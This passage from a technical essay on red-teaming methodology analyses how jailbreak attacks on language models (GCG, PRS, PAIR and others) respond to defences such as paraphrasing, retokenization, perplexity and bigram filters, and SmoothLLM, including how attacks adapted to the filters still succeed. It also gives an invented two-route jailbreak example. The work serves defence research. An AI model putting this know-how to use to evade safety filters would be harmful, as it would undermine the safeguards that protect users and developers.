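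Random suffixes are especially useful when an attack has several parts. For example, an attacker may also write the opening words of the model's reply, and this can work without any suffix. Comparing an optimised suffix with a random one, while keeping the opening words the same, shows what the optimised suffix adds.

### The cost to ordinary use

A defence can stop an attack by leaving the model unable to do much of anything, and such a model is as useless for diagnosis as one that refuses every message. In one version of their adversarial training, Jain and colleagues trained the model towards refusals and away from the harmful answers in their data, and it ended up repeating a single token in reply to almost every prompt. They called it practically unusable and did not report its robustness.

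Retokenization did much less damage. AlpacaEval uses an automatic judge to compare a model's answers with those of an older model. At a dropout rate of 0.4, Vicuna's share of wins fell from 54.4% to 47.6%, and Guanaco's fell from 53.2% to 48.9%. Guanaco therefore lost slightly less of its general ability than Vicuna, although the suffix lost more of its effect on Guanaco. If the attack had weakened only because the models understood everything less well, the suffix would more likely have lost more of its effect on Vicuna.

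Some newer models tolerate random tokenization well. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) reports that, with random tokenization, Qwen-2.5 kept 93.4% of its performance on average across a set of ordinary benchmarks, Llama-3.1 kept 87.7% and OLMo-2 kept 73.1%. When every character became a separate token, they kept 90.8%, 79.4% and 62.0%. A retokenization test would therefore be easier to interpret on Qwen-2.5 than on OLMo-2, where a failed attack could more easily reflect a general loss of understanding. Robustness also differs between languages, so an experimenter can't assume that a performance loss measured in English applies to an attack in another language.

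Average scores can hide problems in individual answers. Jain and colleagues print a reply that Vicuna gave at a dropout rate of 0.8, apologising and saying that it isn't sure what the user is asking. Their judge looks for phrases such as "I'm sorry", so it would count this reply as a successful refusal. But the model seems to have been confused, and had not recognised a forbidden request. Reading a sample of the answers helps catch such cases. Jain and colleagues did this and found the answers coherent.

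### Combining defences

Testing an attack against only one defence usually leaves several possible explanations for a drop in its success rate. Paraphrasing changes the tokens and the wording, and also tends to replace unlikely text with fluent prose. An attack that fails after paraphrasing may therefore have depended on its exact tokens, its wording or its unlikely text. Retokenization changes only how the text is split into tokens, so testing against both defences narrows the possibilities. If the attack fails after paraphrasing but still works after retokenization, it probably depends on some property of its characters or words rather than on the particular tokens they form.

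The results for Vicuna are between these two cases. Paraphrasing removed essentially all of the suffix's effect, while retokenization at a rate of 0.4 left 56% of it. The effect therefore seems to have depended on something besides the suffix's exact tokens. However, BPE-dropout at that rate leaves many tokens whole, and the attacks that still worked may have been the ones whose most important tokens were not split. The experimenter could check this by recording which tokens were split in each run and comparing the successful attempts with the failures.

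Different defences also have different side effects. A paraphrasing model may refuse a harmful request itself, which a tokenizer can't do. If both defences weaken an attack, the paraphrasing model's refusals can't be the whole explanation. Two versions of the same defence are less useful for ruling out side effects as the explanation, since two paraphrasing models, for instance, might both refuse the same requests.

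### An attack with two routes

An attack may still work after a property it was using is removed, if it has another way to succeed. The publisher's assistant described earlier must not reveal the endings of detective novels. A reader writes to it in Faroese, which its safety training hardly covered, and also claims to be staging a play in which a librarian reads out the last chapter. In this example, either the language or the story would be enough on its own.

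An experimenter now tests two defences. One translates every message into English. The other deletes any story around the question but keeps the original language. With invented figures, and a success rate of 10% for plain questions in every setting, the results might be:

| What the defences remove | Success rate of the attack | Attack effect | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% | 70 points | 100% |
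| The language | 78% | 68 points | 97% |
| The story | 79% | 69 points | 99% |
| Both | 10% | 0 points | 0% |

The whole effect comes from the language and the story, but each can replace the other, so testing the defences one at a time would suggest that neither matters. As set out earlier, a fall in the attack effect is evidence that the attack relied on something the defence removed. But if the effect doesn't fall, the attack may still have used what the defence removed.

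The losses from separate removals can also add up to more than the whole effect. If the attack had needed both the language and the story, removing either would have eliminated the effect, and the two losses would have added up to 200% of it. So these losses can't in general be treated as shares of the whole.

To find redundant routes, the experimenter has to remove properties in combination. Two properties give four combinations, as in the table, and three give eight. Each combination needs a run with the attack and one without, so testing three properties takes 16 success rates, or 1,600 responses at 100 requests each. The experimenter can reduce the number of runs by starting with a defence that removes many properties at once, such as paraphrasing, and looking for separate causes only if the attack effect falls. The experimenter can also build versions of the attack that contain only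 one of the suspected routes. In the example, a plain question in Faroese would succeed about as often as the full message, which would show directly that the language is enough.

### What counts as success

All these calculations depend on the judge. *Comparison requires valid measurement* gives a formula for how the judge's mistakes affect a measured rate. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge counts as successes, and FPR the share of real failures that it wrongly counts as successes. On average,

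measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Subtracting the measured rate without the attack from the one with it gives

measured effect = (TPR − FPR) × true effect.

A judge with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10% would shrink a true effect of 50 points to 40. If the judge's TPR and FPR are the same in all four measurements, the factor TPR − FPR appears in both E0 and Ed and cancels out of the retained share. So a mediocre judge can still give a good estimate of the retained share.

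The cancellation fails if the judge's error rates change with the attack or the defence, even when its overall accuracy stays the same. In one example from the paper, two systems both have a true success rate of 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on each. The measured rates are 60% and 46%, because the judge's mix of false positives and false negatives differs between the two systems. A defence that changes the style of the model's answers could create a similar gap between A0 and Ad without affecting the attack.

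The most direct solution is a success criterion that requires no judgement. In *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024) count an attack as successful only if the answer contains the word "purple". They had ChatGPT write 3,552 questions that invite the word, such as whether grapes count as a purple food, and kept 285 for the final test. They then trained three models of about seven billion parameters never to use the word.

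The test was meant to separate two ways a defence can fail. If a model produces something harmful, the developer's definition of harmful output may have missed that kind of harm, or the definition may have covered it but not been enforced. It is often hard to tell which happened with real harms. When the forbidden output is "purple", the definition is perfect by construction, so every failure is one of enforcement.

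The training worked on ordinary questions. The best version of each model never used the word, while the untrained models had used it in 85% to 89% of their answers. A GCG suffix made from ten of the training questions then brought the word back in at least 96.5% of answers. Kim and colleagues added further defences and tested each with suffixes made without regard to it, and again with attacks adapted to it:

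| Further defence | Success of the fixed suffixes | Success of the adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing | 0% to 0.4% | 62.5% to 89.8% |
| Perplexity filter | 0% | 75.8% to 100% |
| Four example refusals in the prompt | 0% to 100% | 93.3% to 100% |
| Training on ten suffixes | 0% | 91.3% to 100% |

The ranges cover the three models. All of these defences failed to protect the models, and a vague definition of harm can't explain the failures. The paraphrasing result is still very clear as a diagnosis. Plain questions never produced the word, with or without paraphrasing, so the attack effect fell from at least 96.5 points to almost nothing. ChatGPT did the rewriting, as it had for Jain and colleagues, but it had no reason to refuse a question about grapes, so this test avoids the refusals that complicated the earlier one. The most likely explanation for the drop is that rewriting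 destroyed the suffixes.

The fixed suffixes would also make good positive controls for paraphrasing and perplexity filters. They would be poor controls for the example refusals, because those stopped the suffixes completely on Vicuna but hardly at all on the other two models.

Kim and colleagues also show the opposite problem, where enforcement is perfect but the definition is poor. On a toxic-language benchmark, they blocked every answer that the benchmark's own scoring tool rated as toxic. Measured toxicity, which had ranged from 32% to 92% across five models, fell to zero. Such a filter can't fail the benchmark, however badly the tool defines toxicity. They also used a classifier from another safety benchmark to filter answers to ordinary reading-comprehension questions, and it rejected 64.3% of the answers. A researcher who used that classifier to judge attacks could mistake many harmless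 answers for successful attacks.

An exact criterion can have nothing to do with safety. *Comparison requires valid measurement* gives the example of defining unsafe output as any answer that contains the word "hibiscus". "Purple" is just as arbitrary. It suits a study of how an attack gets past a trained restriction, but a model that has learned to avoid one word may differ from one that has learned to recognise and refuse harmful requests. For example, a suffix might depend on its exact tokens against one model but not the other. An experimenter can run the same defence on both kinds of model and compare the retained shares. If the shares differ, the judge's errors are one possible cause. Having people label a sample from each of the four measurements would show whether the judge's error rates changed between them.

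## What perplexity filters reveal about an attack

A perplexity filter scores a text before the target model reads it, so an experimenter can count the flagged messages without a judge. In logarithms, the formula given earlier is a plain average:

log(perplexity) = average of −log p(token *i* | all earlier tokens).

A token with a probability of 1 in 20 contributes about 3 to this average, and one with a probability of 1 in 3,000 contributes about 8.

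### How an average hides a suffix

Suppose a message has 180 tokens of ordinary prose, averaging 3 per token, followed by a 20-token suffix averaging 8. For the whole message,

perplexity = exp( (180 × 3 + 20 × 8) / 200 ) = exp(3.5) ≈ 33.

The prose alone has a perplexity of about 20, and the suffix alone about 2,981. A filter with a threshold of 100 would pass the message, even though a tenth of it is gibberish. Passing a filter that averages perplexity over the whole text therefore doesn't show that all of the text is fluent.

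The score also depends on how much ordinary text comes with the suffix. The message would score 245 with 20 tokens of the same prose and 21 with 1,980 tokens. An experimenter who tests one suffix on short and long requests could mistake this effect of length for a difference in the attack.

A windowed filter scores short stretches of a text separately and rejects the whole text if any stretch scores above the threshold. In the example, a window that covers only the suffix scores 2,981, however long the message is. *LatentBreak* (2025) plots the perplexity of ten-token windows for several attacks on the same request. For the attacks that add an optimised suffix, perplexity jumps where the suffix begins.

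Perplexity varies more between short windows of ordinary text than between long passages. A rare surname with a probability of about 1 in 1.2 million has a negative log-probability of 14. It raises the perplexity of a 200-token text of ordinary prose from 20 to 21, but it raises that of a ten-token window from 20 to 60. A windowed filter therefore needs a higher threshold to pass the same ordinary text.

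### The filter on optimised suffixes

Jain and colleagues measured perplexity with each target model itself. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any plain request in AdvBench, the set of harmful requests they tested on. For the windowed filter, they split each text into ten-token chunks and set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any chunk in those requests. Neither filter could flag a plain request, so when one flagged a request with an attack suffix, the suffix must have been the cause.

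The whole-text filter let through 1% of the messages with suffixes on ChatGLM-6B and none on the other four models. The windowed filter blocked all of them on all five models.

The false-alarm rate mentioned earlier, about one ordinary prompt in ten, comes from running the filters on AlpacaEval's instructions. On average, the whole-text filter flagged 6.3% of them and the windowed filter 8.9%. The windowed figure ranged from 2.5% with ChatGLM as the scoring model to 16.2% with Guanaco. AdvBench requests are mostly short English commands, so a threshold taken from them may be too strict for the more varied requests people make of an assistant. The filters flag text that is less predictable than those commands, and such text need not be gibberish.

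### Fluent attacks

*Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tested a perplexity filter, which measures a text's fluency and not its intent, on 100 prompt injections written in natural language. The researchers set the filter's threshold at the highest perplexity among those same injections, which guaranteed that it flagged none of them.

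Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) give better evidence in *Breaking the Assumptions*. They collected 100 jailbreak prompts, mainly role-plays, invented scenarios and other fluent text, from more than 40 public sources. Before looking at the results, they predicted that a windowed perplexity filter would detect almost none of them at any threshold. They tested the prompts at five thresholds with six models, and the filter flagged none of the 3,000 resulting records. Those records repeat the same 100 prompts, so they are weaker evidence than their number implies, but they still suggest that the filter would catch few jailbreaks of this kind.

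Their success rates also show how noisy these comparisons can be. The average attack success rate fell from 13.3% without the filter to 11.5% with it, and on one model, Phi-4, it fell from 24% to 11%. The filter had flagged nothing, so the drop must have come from randomness in the models' answers or some unnoticed difference between the runs. Because a filter only blocks messages, it can't prevent more successes than the number of messages it flags, so an experimenter can catch this kind of error by reporting both the flagged messages and the successful attacks.

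*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports a similar result for prompt injection against Google's Gemini 2.0. An attack in which another language model writes and revises the injected text succeeded 99.8% of the time with a perplexity filter in place.

### Adding fluency to the attacker's goal

The filter results don't show whether a suffix has to be unlikely text to work. Jain and colleagues provided some evidence on this by changing the optimiser's goal to also reward low perplexity, with varying weight, and testing the resulting suffixes on 100 requests.

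As the weight on low perplexity increased, the attack quickly weakened, until requests with a suffix succeeded less often than requests without one. When low perplexity made up a tenth of the goal, nearly all the suffixes passed the whole-text filter, but only about 20% passed the windowed one. Jain and colleagues say that at that weight the attack worked about as well as no attack.

Suffix length made a large difference, however. At the same weight, 10-token suffixes succeeded 52% of the time on average, compared with 32% for 20 tokens and 34% for 5. The 10-token suffixes also passed the windowed filter most often, 32% of the time. Jain and colleagues don't report how many suffixes both passed and succeeded, but for 10 tokens it can't be more than 32%. If changing one search setting improved the results this much, changing others might have improved them further.

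Jain and colleagues concluded that the optimiser could not make the text natural and prevent a refusal at the same time. An image optimiser can change thousands of pixels by tiny amounts, so it can usually make progress on one goal without undoing progress on another. Text optimisers have to replace whole tokens, and a replacement that makes the text more natural may remove whatever was preventing the refusal. The team attributed the failure to the optimisers of the time and did not claim that jailbreaks need unlikely text.

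### A filter built from pairs of tokens

Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, examined the same question with stronger search methods and safety-trained models. They say the low success rates reported in 2023 had created "a false sense of security". This is a fair criticism of anyone who relied on those rates for protection, but Jain and colleagues had warned that better optimisers might appear.

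Boreiko and colleagues also replaced the neural scoring model with a bigram model, which is little more than a table of how often one token follows another. They counted adjacent pairs in a trillion tokens of text, including web pages, books, scientific papers, Reddit posts and computer code. The model estimates the probability that token *b* follows token *a* as

p(*b* | *a*) = (number of times *b* follows *a*) / (number of times *a* appears).

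Adding one to the count of every possible pair keeps the probability of an unseen pair above zero. The filter then moves an eight-token window along the text one token at a time. Each window contains seven adjacent pairs, and its perplexity is

(1/p₁ × 1/p₂ × … × 1/p₇)^(1/7).

Counting token pairs is a crude way to model language, since it considers only one previous token. But it doesn't depend on any particular language model, scoring a pair takes only a table lookup, and researchers can see which pairs raised a text's score. Longer sequences separated attacks from ordinary text less well, because many ordinary sequences were missing from the counts.

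The team set the threshold at 38,276, which let through 99.9% of the windows in a sample of real text. It also let through 99.9% of 27,630 ordinary prompts from a separate collection. It blocked all 95 of the GCG suffixes the team had used to choose the window size.

This threshold is very permissive. The tokenizer has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so a model that assigned every next token the same probability would give any text a perplexity of 32,000. The filter blocks only windows whose perplexity under the bigram model is even higher. For example, suppose ordinary pairs have a probability of 1 in 100 and unseen pairs 1 in a million. A window with four unseen pairs out of seven would score about 19,000 and pass, while one with five would score about 72,000 and fail. An attack that passes this filter may therefore still look very strange.

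Normal text can also score high if it is rare in the counts. When Boreiko and colleagues translated 300 harmful requests into other languages, the filter rejected 68.7% of them in Finnish, 52.3% in Polish and 29% in German, compared with 0.3% in the original English. They attribute the high rates mainly to languages with complex word forms. The writing system may matter more, because the filter rejected at most 1% of the translations into Russian, Japanese, Korean and Chinese, but at least 17% of the translations into each of the eight Latin-alphabet languages tested. A researcher who ran this filter on a jailbreak in Finnish could therefore wrongly conclude that the attack relied on gibberish.

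### Ten models before and after adaptation

Boreiko and colleagues tested five attacks on ten models with between one and 13 billion parameters. They used 300 harmful requests and gave every model the same safety instructions. For each attack they measured the success rate without the filter, with the filter and the original attack, and with the filter and a version of the attack adapted to it. The averages over the ten models were:

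| Attack | How it produces its text | No filter | Filter, original attack | Filter, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRS | Random search for a suffix, with a hand-written template around the request | 89% | 0% | 82% |
| GCG | Gradient-guided search for a suffix | 28% | 1% | 24% |
| AutoDAN | Repeated variation and selection of a passage placed before the request | 22% | 16% | 19% |
| PAIR | Another model rewrites the request | 13% | 13% | 13% |
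| BEAST | Search among tokens that the target model considers likely | 10% | 9% | 10% |

The 1% for GCG is the average of the results for the ten models. The paper prints 9%, which appears to be the sum of those results.

The filter stopped the original PRS attack completely and GCG almost completely, but it had little effect on PAIR and BEAST, whose text comes from a language model. These static results show only that PRS and GCG used text with very unlikely stretches. Both attacks kept most of their success when adapted to pass the filter, so most of it did not require stretches that unlikely. Even under this constraint, PRS was by far the strongest of the five attacks, and GCG did better on average than the three designed to produce more fluent text.

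The constraint lowered the success rate of PRS from 82% to 63% on Llama 2 7B, from 95% to 80% on Llama 3 8B, and from 95% to 81% on the smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B. On the other seven models, the rate fell by no more than 5 points. With 300 requests per model, chance is very unlikely to explain the three large drops.

Boreiko and colleagues don't report how often the models answered the plain requests, so readers can't calculate the attack effect or its retained share. The success rates of the weakest attacks give a rough idea of how low this baseline might be. AutoDAN succeeded on only 1% of requests to Llama 2 7B, which suggests that this model rarely answered the plain requests. Every attack on Vicuna 13B and Starling 7B succeeded at least 16% of the time, so their baselines may have been higher.

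The hand-written template in PRS is a more serious problem because it might account for much of the attack's success. If so, replacing one suffix with a more ordinary one would matter little. Running the random-suffix control described earlier, once with rare pairs and once with common ones, would help here. The GCG results are easier to interpret because that attack has no template, but it was much weaker to begin with.

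Adapting to the filter also cost more computation. On the first 50 requests to Llama 2 7B, Boreiko and colleagues compared the bigram filter with one that used Llama 2's own perplexity in windows. They measured cost in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer:

| Filter | PRS success rate | Median cost in operations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 3.42 × 10¹⁶ |
| Bigram model | 62% | 5.17 × 10¹⁶ |
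| Llama 2, in windows | 62% | 2.34 × 10¹⁷ |

The bigram filter increased the computation needed for the attack by about half, while the Llama 2 filter multiplied it by nearly seven. The adapted attack succeeded equally often against both. Boreiko and colleagues think the Llama 2 filter gives a misleading impression of security, since much of its apparent strength comes from the computation needed to run a language model on every candidate text. A researcher who stopped the search after a fixed amount of computation could wrongly conclude that the attack needed unlikely text.

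### Which pairs the attacks used

Because the scorer is a table, Boreiko and colleagues could look up every pair of tokens in a successful suffix. They ranked all pairs by their frequency in the trillion-token corpus and compared the attacks with ordinary prompts.

On Llama 2 7B, the original PRS suffixes contained many pairs that never appear in the counted text. The adapted suffixes rarely contained such pairs, and their other pairs were much closer in frequency to those in ordinary prompts. The filter forces some of this shift, because a suffix made mostly of unseen pairs can't pass. It is more informative that 63% of the attacks still succeeded after the shift.

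On Llama 3.1 8B, the original suffixes already used more common pairs, and adapting the attack only lowered its success rate from 97% to 96%. Boreiko and colleagues suggest that the developers of Llama 3.1 may have included attacks in its safety training, making the model more resistant to gibberish. If so, an attack would need more natural suffixes to succeed, even without a filter.

This explanation fits the results, but nobody has tested it directly. The tokenizers could also be responsible. The bigram model counts Llama 2 tokens, while Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary about four times as large. Many of its tokens are probably longer pieces of words, which the Llama 2 tokenizer splits into fragments that often occur together. A random string of Llama 3.1 tokens could therefore score as more natural under the bigram model than a random string of Llama 2 tokens. Scoring random strings from both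 vocabularies would show how much of the difference this explains. Either way, the original suffixes for Llama 3.1 were still far from ordinary text, since the filter blocked every successful one.

Boreiko and colleagues also traced the pairs to the text collections they occur in. On Llama 2 7B, adapted GCG suffixes used more pairs from Reddit and fewer from computer code than the counted text as a whole, while adapted PRS suffixes were closer to the overall mixture. For most of the models they examined, both attacks used pairs found in code.

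These counts describe what successful suffixes contain, but they don't show that Reddit phrases or fragments of code helped prevent refusals. The search may have tried such pairs more often, or the filter may have passed them more easily. Comparing successful suffixes with failed ones from the same search would help. If both contain the same mixture of pairs, the mixture probably reflects how the search works and has little to do with what the model responds to.

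### Necessary property or by-product?

High perplexity is necessary to an attack if no version works without it, and a by-product if the search produces unlikely text for reasons unrelated to how the attack works.

The unreadable text in these suffixes is probably a by-product of the search. The original GCG and PRS searches selected suffixes that made a particular reply more likely, without favouring readable text. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about a billion different pairs, most of which no one would ever write, so a search that swaps tokens without regard to fluency will end up with gibberish even if only two or three of the tokens affect the model.

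If even one low-perplexity version of an attack works, the attack does not need high perplexity, but a failed search for such a version is poor evidence that it does, as explained earlier. The 2025 experiment produced many successes, while the 2023 experiment produced mostly failures, so the 2025 experiment is stronger evidence, at least about the extreme perplexities that its filter blocks.

The successful suffixes were still very odd text. On Llama 2 7B, adapting PRS to the bigram filter reduced the median bigram perplexity of its suffixes from about 12 million to 36,045, just under the filter's limit of 38,276. Their perplexity under Llama 2 fell from about 784,000 to 56,000. Boreiko and colleagues also built a windowed filter from Llama 2 and set its threshold at 5,000 to pass 99.9% of ordinary text. The suffixes that passed the bigram filter would probably have failed this one, although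 PRS did equally well when the team adapted it to the Llama 2 filter instead. Even a perplexity of 5,000 is far above that of fluent prose. PRS therefore doesn't need extremely unlikely text, but these results don't establish whether it needs text that is moderately unlikely.

When Boreiko and colleagues set a stricter filter that passed only 95% of ordinary text, PRS struggled to succeed more than 25% of the time on Llama 2. This gives some reason to think that unlikely text is what gets past that model's safety training. But a stricter filter also leaves fewer strings to choose from, so the search may have failed to find the ones that work. Boreiko and colleagues suspect that a better adaptive attack exists.

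The adapted suffixes' perplexity scores also don't show whether unlikely text is more effective. If it were, a search would favour suffixes that score close to the filter's limit. But suffixes would tend to score close to the limit even if unlikely text gave no advantage, because far more strings lie just below the limit than well below it.

Giving the constrained search more computation could help separate these explanations. If the success rate kept rising towards the unconstrained rate, the search would have been the obstacle. If it levelled off well below that rate despite much more computation and several search methods, that would strengthen the case that the attack depends on unlikely text.

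Another approach is to change how the search proposes text and keep the rest of the attack the same. *Diffusion Language Models for Perplexity-Aware Black-Box Attacks* (2026) does this for harmless-looking prompts that make a model generate far too much text. In two attack frameworks, the paper compares prompts proposed at random with prompts proposed by a diffusion language model, which can produce a text by refining all of it over several steps. The diffusion model's prompts were much closer to natural English in both frameworks, though the gap was smaller in one. At least part of the random prompts' high perplexity must therefore have come from the search.

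Most of these more natural prompts were still unusual. A filter that wrongly flagged 1% of real user prompts caught about two-thirds of the successful attack prompts, and a stricter filter that wrongly flagged 5% caught 94.2%. The attack is also designed to cause excessive output, which doesn't require overcoming a refusal, so its results may not carry over to jailbreaks.

The evidence best supports the view that extreme perplexity in optimised suffixes is largely a by-product of the search. Unlikely text still seems to help more against some models than others, and may help more against Llama 2 7B than Llama 3.1 8B. This conclusion applies to the attack method, which can produce many different suffixes. A particular suffix may still depend on its strange tokens, because the search selected them for their effect on the model. Replacing them with likelier ones changes the wording as well as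 the perplexity, so if the suffix then fails, either change could be the cause.

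## What paraphrasing and random edits reveal about an attack

Unlike a perplexity filter, paraphrasing lets the target model respond, but to a reworded version of the message. If the attack then fails, the experimenter has to work out what the rewording removed.

### From the attacker's message to the target model

Jain and colleagues gave gpt-3.5-turbo, a version of ChatGPT, the whole message, including both the request and the suffix, with a short instruction to paraphrase it. They limited each paraphrase to 100 tokens and set the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is, to 0.7, so the same message could produce different paraphrases. The target model received only the paraphrase.

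Suppose someone asks the publisher's assistant to name the murderer and adds a string of word fragments and punctuation. The rewriter can rephrase the request, perhaps as a question about who committed the crime. The fragments have no meaning to rephrase, so the rewriter will probably leave them out. The assistant then receives an ordinary forbidden question and refuses it.

Jain and colleagues print two of their paraphrases, and neither contains any trace of the suffix. They say that ChatGPT ignored the suffix in most cases. The success rates were:

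| Model | Attack | Attack, paraphrased | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 79% | 5% | 5% |
| Guanaco-7B | 96% | 33% | 31% |
| Alpaca-7B | 96% | 88% | 95% |

On Vicuna and Guanaco, paraphrasing cut the attack's success rate to within two percentage points of the no-attack rate. These models still received the meaning of the requests, so the attack must have relied on something in the original string that paraphrasing removed. The individual results for Vicuna fit this explanation. Jain and colleagues say that successful attacks fell from 74 to 5, but a rate of 79% on 100 requests implies 79 successes, so 74 is probably the number that paraphrasing stopped. No attack that had failed before paraphrasing succeeded after it.

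If ChatGPT deleted the suffix when it paraphrased the attack, only a reworded version of the plain request was left, which should succeed about as often as the plain request. The experiment would then show that the attack fails without its suffix, which we already know from the no-attack rates, but not whether the suffix needs its exact wording. Testing that requires an edit that leaves most of the suffix in place.

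### A missing success rate

Jain and colleagues published three of the four success rates that a diagnostic test needs. They did not report how often the models answered plain requests after paraphrasing.

This hardly matters for Vicuna. A success rate can't be below zero, so the attack added at most 5 points under paraphrasing, compared with 74 without it, which is no more than 7% of the original effect. The result for Guanaco is less certain. If paraphrasing lowered the success rate of plain requests from 31% to 20%, the suffix would still be adding 13 points, a fifth of its original effect.

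The Alpaca result shows that paraphrasing can lower success in this way. Jain and colleagues attribute the drop below the no-attack rate to ChatGPT refusing to paraphrase some requests. They see these refusals as a possible second benefit of the defence, because the attacker also has to get past the paraphrasing model's safety training.

The Alpaca result also puts a rough limit on how much these refusals can explain. Since Alpaca rarely refuses, the attack's 88% success rate against it suggests that ChatGPT refused to paraphrase no more than about 12% of the requests. If ChatGPT refused at a similar rate in the Vicuna test, its refusals would account for at most 12 points of the 74-point fall. This estimate depends on the judge, which looked only for refusal phrases in the target's answer. If ChatGPT sent Alpaca an apology instead of a paraphrase and Alpaca replied politely, the judge might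 have counted the reply as a successful attack.

### What else the rewriter may have done

A rewriter can reduce an attack's success in several ways that have little to do with exact wording:

| What the rewriter may have done | How to check |
|---|---|
| Deleted the suffix | Tell the rewriter to keep every part of the message, and measure how much of the suffix remains |
| Refused | Count the refusals, or repeat the test with a rewriter that has no safety training |
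| Answered the request | Read the rewritten messages and mark those that contain an answer |
| Shortened the message | Compare lengths before and after, and repeat with a higher limit |
| Made the harmful intent plainer | Have people compare the original request with the paraphrase |

If an experimenter discards the messages that the rewriter refused, they should discard the same requests from all four measurements. The rewriter probably refuses the most obviously harmful requests, which the target model is also most likely to refuse. Dropping them only from the paraphrased attack would make that attack look stronger than it is.

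Jain and colleagues occasionally saw ChatGPT answer harmless instructions instead of paraphrasing them. Vicuna then received the answer as if it were the user's message and thanked the user for the information. The team suspects that such mix-ups contributed to the drop in AlpacaEval scores under this defence, which was about 10% for Vicuna and Alpaca and 15% for Guanaco.

The 100-token limit probably made little difference to the short AdvBench requests, but it would cut most of a role-play several hundred tokens long. If that attack then failed, the experimenter might blame the new wording when the real cause was the missing text.

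Both printed paraphrases also made the harm more explicit. One added "illegally" to a request about breaking into a network, and the other added "deliberately" to a request about crashing a car. A safety-trained model may be more likely to refuse these versions, with or without a suffix.

The experimenter can separate this from the loss of the suffix by attaching the original suffix to the paraphrased request. If the attack works as well as before, the drop in success came from losing the suffix. If it still fails, either the new wording made the request harder to jailbreak or the suffix works only with the old wording. Trying several paraphrases of each request would help to tell these two explanations apart, since only some will make the harm plainer.

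### Readable attacks can depend on their wording too

*Jailbreaking Large Language Models Through Alignment Vulnerabilities in Out-of-Distribution Settings* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) tested an attack that rewrites the request in obscure, formal English, without gibberish, and adds some standard jailbreak instructions. The idea is that safety training mostly covers ordinary phrasing, so a model may fail to recognise a forbidden request in unusual words. Three people compared the obscure requests with the originals and judged that most had kept their meaning.

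The team then had ChatGPT or GPT-4 paraphrase the attack before it reached each of seven models:

| Target model | Original attack | Paraphrased by ChatGPT | Paraphrased by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 100% | 69% | 74% |
| Llama 2 7B | 84% | 40% | 31% |
| Llama 2 70B | 75% | 24% | 28% |
| Llama 3 8B | 52% | 15% | 13% |
| Llama 3 70B | 22% | 27% | 18% |
| ChatGPT | 86% | 53% | 66% |
| GPT-4 | 29% | 30% | 18% |

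On Llama 2 70B, paraphrasing reduced the attack's success by about two-thirds. Huang, Tang and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to the paraphrases being less obscure and easier to understand. Paraphrasing tends to turn strange text into ordinary text, whether it contains random tokens or rare words, so a large drop doesn't prove that an attack relies on gibberish.

The paper says the attack's success rate fell on every model, but when ChatGPT did the rewriting, the rate rose by about 4 points on Llama 3 70B and 1 point on GPT-4. Differences this small could be due to chance. If each rate comes from all 520 AdvBench requests, the standard error of the larger difference is about 2.6 points.

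Paraphrasing may also have weakened the attack by garbling one of the added instructions, which dictates how the reply should begin. When Huang, Tang and colleagues left out that instruction and kept the obscure English, success on Llama 2 70B fell from 75% to 32%, nearly as far as it fell with paraphrasing. This can't be the whole explanation, because leaving out the instruction made almost no difference on ChatGPT, where paraphrasing still lowered the success rate by 20 points or more.

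The paper also describes the rewriter's instructions inconsistently. One passage gives an ordinary instruction to paraphrase, while another gives one that would make the text harder to understand. The explanation about obscurity makes sense only if the team used the ordinary instruction.

Unreadable suffixes, such as GCG's, sometimes still work after paraphrasing. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *NonTextual Target Attack*, measured several attacks on Llama 3 8B with 100 AdvBench requests. Paraphrasing lowered GCG's success rate from 24% to 15%, and that of PAIR, whose text is readable, from 66% to 38%. Both attacks lost about 40% of their success. But GCG's 9-point drop has a standard error of nearly 6 points, so the true loss could be anything from nothing to most of the attack's success.

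This study used a newer target model and a trained classifier as its judge, so the contrast with the near-total loss on Vicuna has several possible causes. It also doesn't report success rates for requests without the suffix. If Llama 3 answered some of these, the suffix was not responsible for all of the remaining 15%.

### Changing a few characters

Random character edits avoid the main weakness of the paraphrasing test because they leave most of the suffix in place. *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) used three kinds of edit. An insertion adds random characters at random places, a swap replaces randomly chosen characters with random ones, and a patch replaces a continuous run of characters. The percentage *q* sets how much of the text changes.

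The first experiments edited only the suffix, which suits diagnosis well because the request stays intact. Without edits, GCG succeeded 98% of the time on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2. Changing between 5% and 20% of the suffix's characters at least halved the success rate in nearly every case. At 10%, some kinds of edit brought the rate below 1%, although the paper's text and its figure caption are inconsistent about which kinds.

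Changing 10% of a suffix's characters affects a much larger share of its tokens. The suffixes for Vicuna averaged 106 characters. If they had GCG's usual 20 tokens, each token covered about five characters, and changing one character in ten would alter eight or nine tokens. The result shows that the suffix can't tolerate damage to roughly 40% of its tokens, which is a weaker claim than that every character matters.

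Robey and colleagues used this finding to build a defence called SmoothLLM. It makes several copies of the whole message, including the request, and randomly edits each one. The target model answers every copy, and a judge decides whether each answer is a jailbreak. If more than half are jailbreaks, SmoothLLM returns one of them at random. Otherwise it returns one of the safe answers. With swaps and more than six copies, GCG's success rate fell below 1% on both models.

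### Why the vote complicates the result

Let α be the probability that a single edited copy fails to jailbreak the model. If the copies are independent, the probability that the defence stops the attack is

P(attack stopped) = Σ C(N, *t*) α^*t* (1 − α)^(N − *t*), summed from *t* = N/2 (rounded up) to N.

Here C(N, *t*) is the number of ways to choose *t* copies out of N. With ten copies, the defence stops the attack 99.4% of the time when α = 80%, but only 15% of the time when α = 30%. The vote pushes results towards the extremes, so an attack that fails on most edited copies looks almost completely fragile, and one that survives on most of them looks more robust than it is.

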